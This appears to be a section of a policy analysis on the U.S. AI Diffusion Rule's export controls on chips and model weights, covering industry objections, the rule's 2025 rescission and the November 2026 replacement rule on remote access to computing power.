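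The rule exempted published weights, so an American developer that needed a licence to give its closed model to one bank in Brazil could publish the same weights for everyone, including users in China, without one. BIS knew about this awkward result but defended the exemption. No known open model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Publication also helped small companies and independent safety researchers, so BIS judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It relied partly on a July 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which warned that restricting publication could slow safety research and push investment and talent to more permissive countries.

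If open models follow a few months behind closed ones, the weights control protects only a temporary lead. The lead is longer in some dangerous areas, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. Such delays could still give the government time to prepare safeguards, as BIS wanted, but that is a much smaller aim than keeping the capability from adversaries permanently.

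Companies would also have struggled to classify some of their own models. A developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations needed no further analysis, but one above that threshold had to estimate how much compute it would take to match the best open model, using benchmarks that the rule did not name. If it had trained on another company's model, it might also need to know that model's training compute, which developers often keep secret. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that companies unsure how to classify a model could ask BIS for a ruling, which the rule allowed. Companies could also rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any had been published.

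## Objections, withdrawal and repeal, January 2025 to November 2026

U.S. technology companies began criticizing the Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. Oracle and Microsoft both accepted that the U.S. government should control some chip exports, but disagreed with BIS, and partly with each other, about which ones.

### What the companies objected to

On the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "unprecedented and misguided". He argued that American firms had gained their lead by competing freely around the world, and that worldwide licensing would weaken them without improving security. Nvidia had a great deal to lose, with over 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI (Fortune, 2025).

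When she announced the rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would manage security risks without stifling innovation or U.S. leadership, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Nvidia's statement gave no estimate of lost sales. The company was selling nearly every data-centre chip it could get made at the time, so in the short run a limit on sales to Malaysia would mostly have sent chips to other buyers.

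Nvidia also complained that the rule covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) made the same point. BIS had written that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology, and the association called this "simply incorrect" because the controls applied to consumer products and older chips regardless of their intended use. The industry was right about the legal scope. But BIS had extended its exception for chips not designed for data centres to every country outside the third tier, so the burden for gaming cards was mainly checking and paperwork.

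*Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), published on 5 January by Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck, objected that BIS was regulating nearly all commercial cloud services to catch a few dangerous uses. Glueck accepted controls on weapons design and on the training of frontier models. He argued that data centres large enough for such training draw too much power to hide, so BIS could find out who ran them and regulate only those. He also thought FedRAMP High, the security standard for approved companies, made no sense for thousands of commercial data centres that held no government data.

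Glueck was writing about a draft, and some of his complaints don't apply to the published rule. He described the small-order exception as a cap shared by all sellers to a country, but the final version gave each buyer its own allowance. He also predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80% and give it to China, but showed no calculation. By the figures CSIS cited, over three quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the first tier, where sales would have stayed nearly unlimited. On that measure, U.S. firms could have lost at most a quarter of the existing market, though the second tier's share might have grown.

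In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025), Microsoft president Brad Smith endorsed the security requirements that Oracle disliked and asked for more money for the Commerce Department to carry them out. Smith objected to the second tier because it included friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, and limited how much American companies could build there. He wanted BIS to drop the quantity limits and keep the security standards.

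The companies' positions roughly matched their interests. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) includes "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in its subtitle. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia a few months earlier, and a limit of 7% of a company's chips in any one country like Malaysia is harder on a firm that concentrates its foreign capacity than on one that spreads it out.

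### Allies in the second tier

The rule put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the first tier and 17 in the second, although goods normally move freely within the EU's single market. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern the same day. They said it was in America's own interest for the whole EU to buy chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

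BIS's answer to this was that a second-tier government could double its country's allocation by giving security assurances. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) therefore treated chip sales under the rule as diplomatic leverage. Using that leverage may have been a reasonable way to deal with the Gulf states, but it is harder to see what Washington needed from Portugal.

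Anthropic supported the rule in an April 2025 comment but asked for changes. It wanted second-tier countries with good security to get more chips through intergovernmental agreements, and BIS to get more money for enforcement. It also asked BIS to lower the small-order limit, because smugglers could use orders that nobody reviewed. Glueck had called the small-order exception "essentially a null set". Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it buys computing power and competes with foreign developers.

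### Would the limits have mattered, and could China have filled the gap?

The limits were probably too high to affect most countries soon. At around $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion, and few second-tier countries had buyers on that scale. The exceptions were countries with large data-centre plans. Patel and colleagues listed "Malaysia's Stranded Capacity" among the rule's effects, along with "Western Hyperscale Strength", meaning the position of the largest cloud companies.

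In November 2025 the Trump administration allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Under the diffusion rule, a whole country's allocation would have covered 13,200 of these chips, by CSIS's conversion. Either company might have received its 35,000 by the end of 2026 as a National Validated End User, but only after meeting the rule's security conditions.

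Smith warned that countries facing limits would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that the rule would be "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" (Globes, *Microsoft*, 2025). He added that Beijing was already using the rule to tell governments they could not rely on the United States (Semafor, 2025).

China, however, had few chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, by then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. If all of them had been Huawei's 910C, with a TPP of roughly 12,800, they would have totaled about 2.6 billion TPP, a little over three countries' allocations. Kessler had just withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, so he had no obvious reason to understate the Chinese threat that the rule's critics had described.

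CSIS made a longer-term version of the argument. It expected second-tier governments to drift gradually away from U.S. control as they tried to reduce their dependence on Washington, much as Western governments had with China. It also pointed out that the rule exempted published weights, which gave these countries a reason to favour open models, and that China was presenting itself as the patron of open development. The point about open models seems weaker, since the weights control applied only above 10²⁶ operations and hardly any second-tier developer was near that. Chinese companies also came to lead in open models even though the rule was never enforced. The worry about drift is plausible, and because it concerns a decade or so, a shortage of Chinese chips in 2025 doesn't refute it.

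### The May 2025 announcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was rescinding the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had raised essentially the same objections. The announcement did not discuss the security argument for controlling large clusters in friendly countries.

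Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a replacement. In the same statement, he said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had described its aim similarly, so the disagreement was mainly about which countries to trust and whether to publish a limit for the rest.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day:

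- The first dealt with Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. U.S. export law forbids people to use an item if they know that someone broke the law in making or supplying it. BIS reasoned that Chinese firms had probably used U.S. technology without permission to design or make these chips, so anyone using them risked a violation.
- The second warned companies about letting Chinese developers train or run models on U.S. chips. Supplying chips to a data centre could require a licence if the seller knew that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.
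- The third described tactics for diverting chips and the checks that sellers should make on new customers.

The first version of the press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated U.S. export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning about "the risks" of using them, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the updated release on 16 May.

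### Eighteen months on the books

BIS had to publish a notice in the Federal Register to remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release cannot do that. It did not publish the notice until November 2026. Some earlier reports, such as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), described the rescission as done. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) more carefully said the department had "initiated" it.

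In the meantime, companies had to guess which parts of the rule still applied. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about provisions that had restated earlier BIS guidance. A seller with a small order for Kazakhstan also could not be sure that BIS would honour an exception from a rule it no longer supported. One administration's promise not to enforce the rule did not bind the next, which could in principle pursue violations up to five years old.

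The most important doubt concerned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had required licences for sales to them since 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, but the Diffusion Rule's general requirement then covered them too. If BIS was not enforcing the general requirement, a company could ask whether it still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia.

In January 2026, BIS published a rule allowing case-by-case approval of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, for buyers in China. The conditions included capping sales of each product to China at half the volume sold to U.S. customers, and requiring buyers to run checks to stop unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). The same rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Kuala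 Lumpur. On 31 May 2026, BIS said explicitly that the headquarters test still applied everywhere.

Even clear rules on chip sales left Chinese companies free to rent computing power. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a foreign data centre could therefore give remote access to chips to a customer that could not legally have received them. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over such access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

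### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the promised replacement in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Unusually, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, which an executive order had renamed.)

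The rule removed the worldwide licence requirement and the limits on quantities in the second tier. It also removed the AIA exception for allied buyers, the LPP exception for small orders, and ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

BIS kept two parts of the framework, the ACM exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster calls this combination a major development. The new controls depend on the foreign direct product rule because most of the chips are made outside the United States.

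#### Licences by country

BIS restored the licence requirements for the groups of countries it had covered before 2025, namely those of concern for national security or missile technology and those under arms embargoes. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an unacceptable risk that buyers there would divert chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

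The requirement for the five added countries does not apply to companies with a U.S. headquarters or a U.S. ultimate parent if the seller or other party moving the chips meets reporting requirements. This exemption gave Microsoft most of what it had asked for. It did less for the governments of Microsoft's customers in Singapore and Indonesia, which the company had listed as friends that did not belong in the second tier.

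| Buyer of data-centre chips | Diffusion Rule as written | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Any number under the AIA exception | No country-based licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Small orders without a licence; larger ones within the country allocation or as a National VEU | No country-based licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Same as the Polish company | Licence required |
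| U.S. cloud company in Malaysia | Up to 7% of its total as a Universal VEU | No country-based licence if the reporting requirements are met |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence required | Licence required |

Companies from other allied countries also lost an advantage in these five markets. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Japanese cloud company could have sought Universal VEU status and built in Malaysia on the same terms as an American one, but the new exclusion covers only American companies.

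#### Licences for remote access

The largest new control covers rented computing power. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. "Knowledge" in U.S. export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement just by not asking.

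Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s. If it rents 700 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips total about 11 million TPP and this control does not apply. If it rents out 1,000, they total about 15.8 million and the rental requires a licence. Splitting the 1,000 between two sites that share resources and work as a unified whole does not avoid the requirement, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers".

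The control also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. The owner or operator must then get the licence, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS thus regulates the chips and what their owner uses them for, without declaring that cloud access is itself an export, so part of the 2009 opinion still holds.

BIS decides these applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not consider them as great a threat. The control covers running models as well as training them, whereas the Diffusion Rule's conditions on renting had focused on training.

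Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster say the rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of these older arrangements. The operators may have bought their chips lawfully and relied on BIS's published view that renting them out was not an export. The threat to restrict future exports may appeal to BIS because an operator that expects to need Nvidia's next chips has reason to comply, whatever a court might decide about the old ones.

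#### Chip factories and later steps

A separate part of the rule requires factories that make or package chips for other companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it.

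John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) emphasised the added scrutiny of foreign data centres. By early December the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had posted answers to common questions and instructions for companies claiming the U.S. exclusion. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Like the Diffusion Rule, this is an interim final rule, so BIS can still revise it in response.
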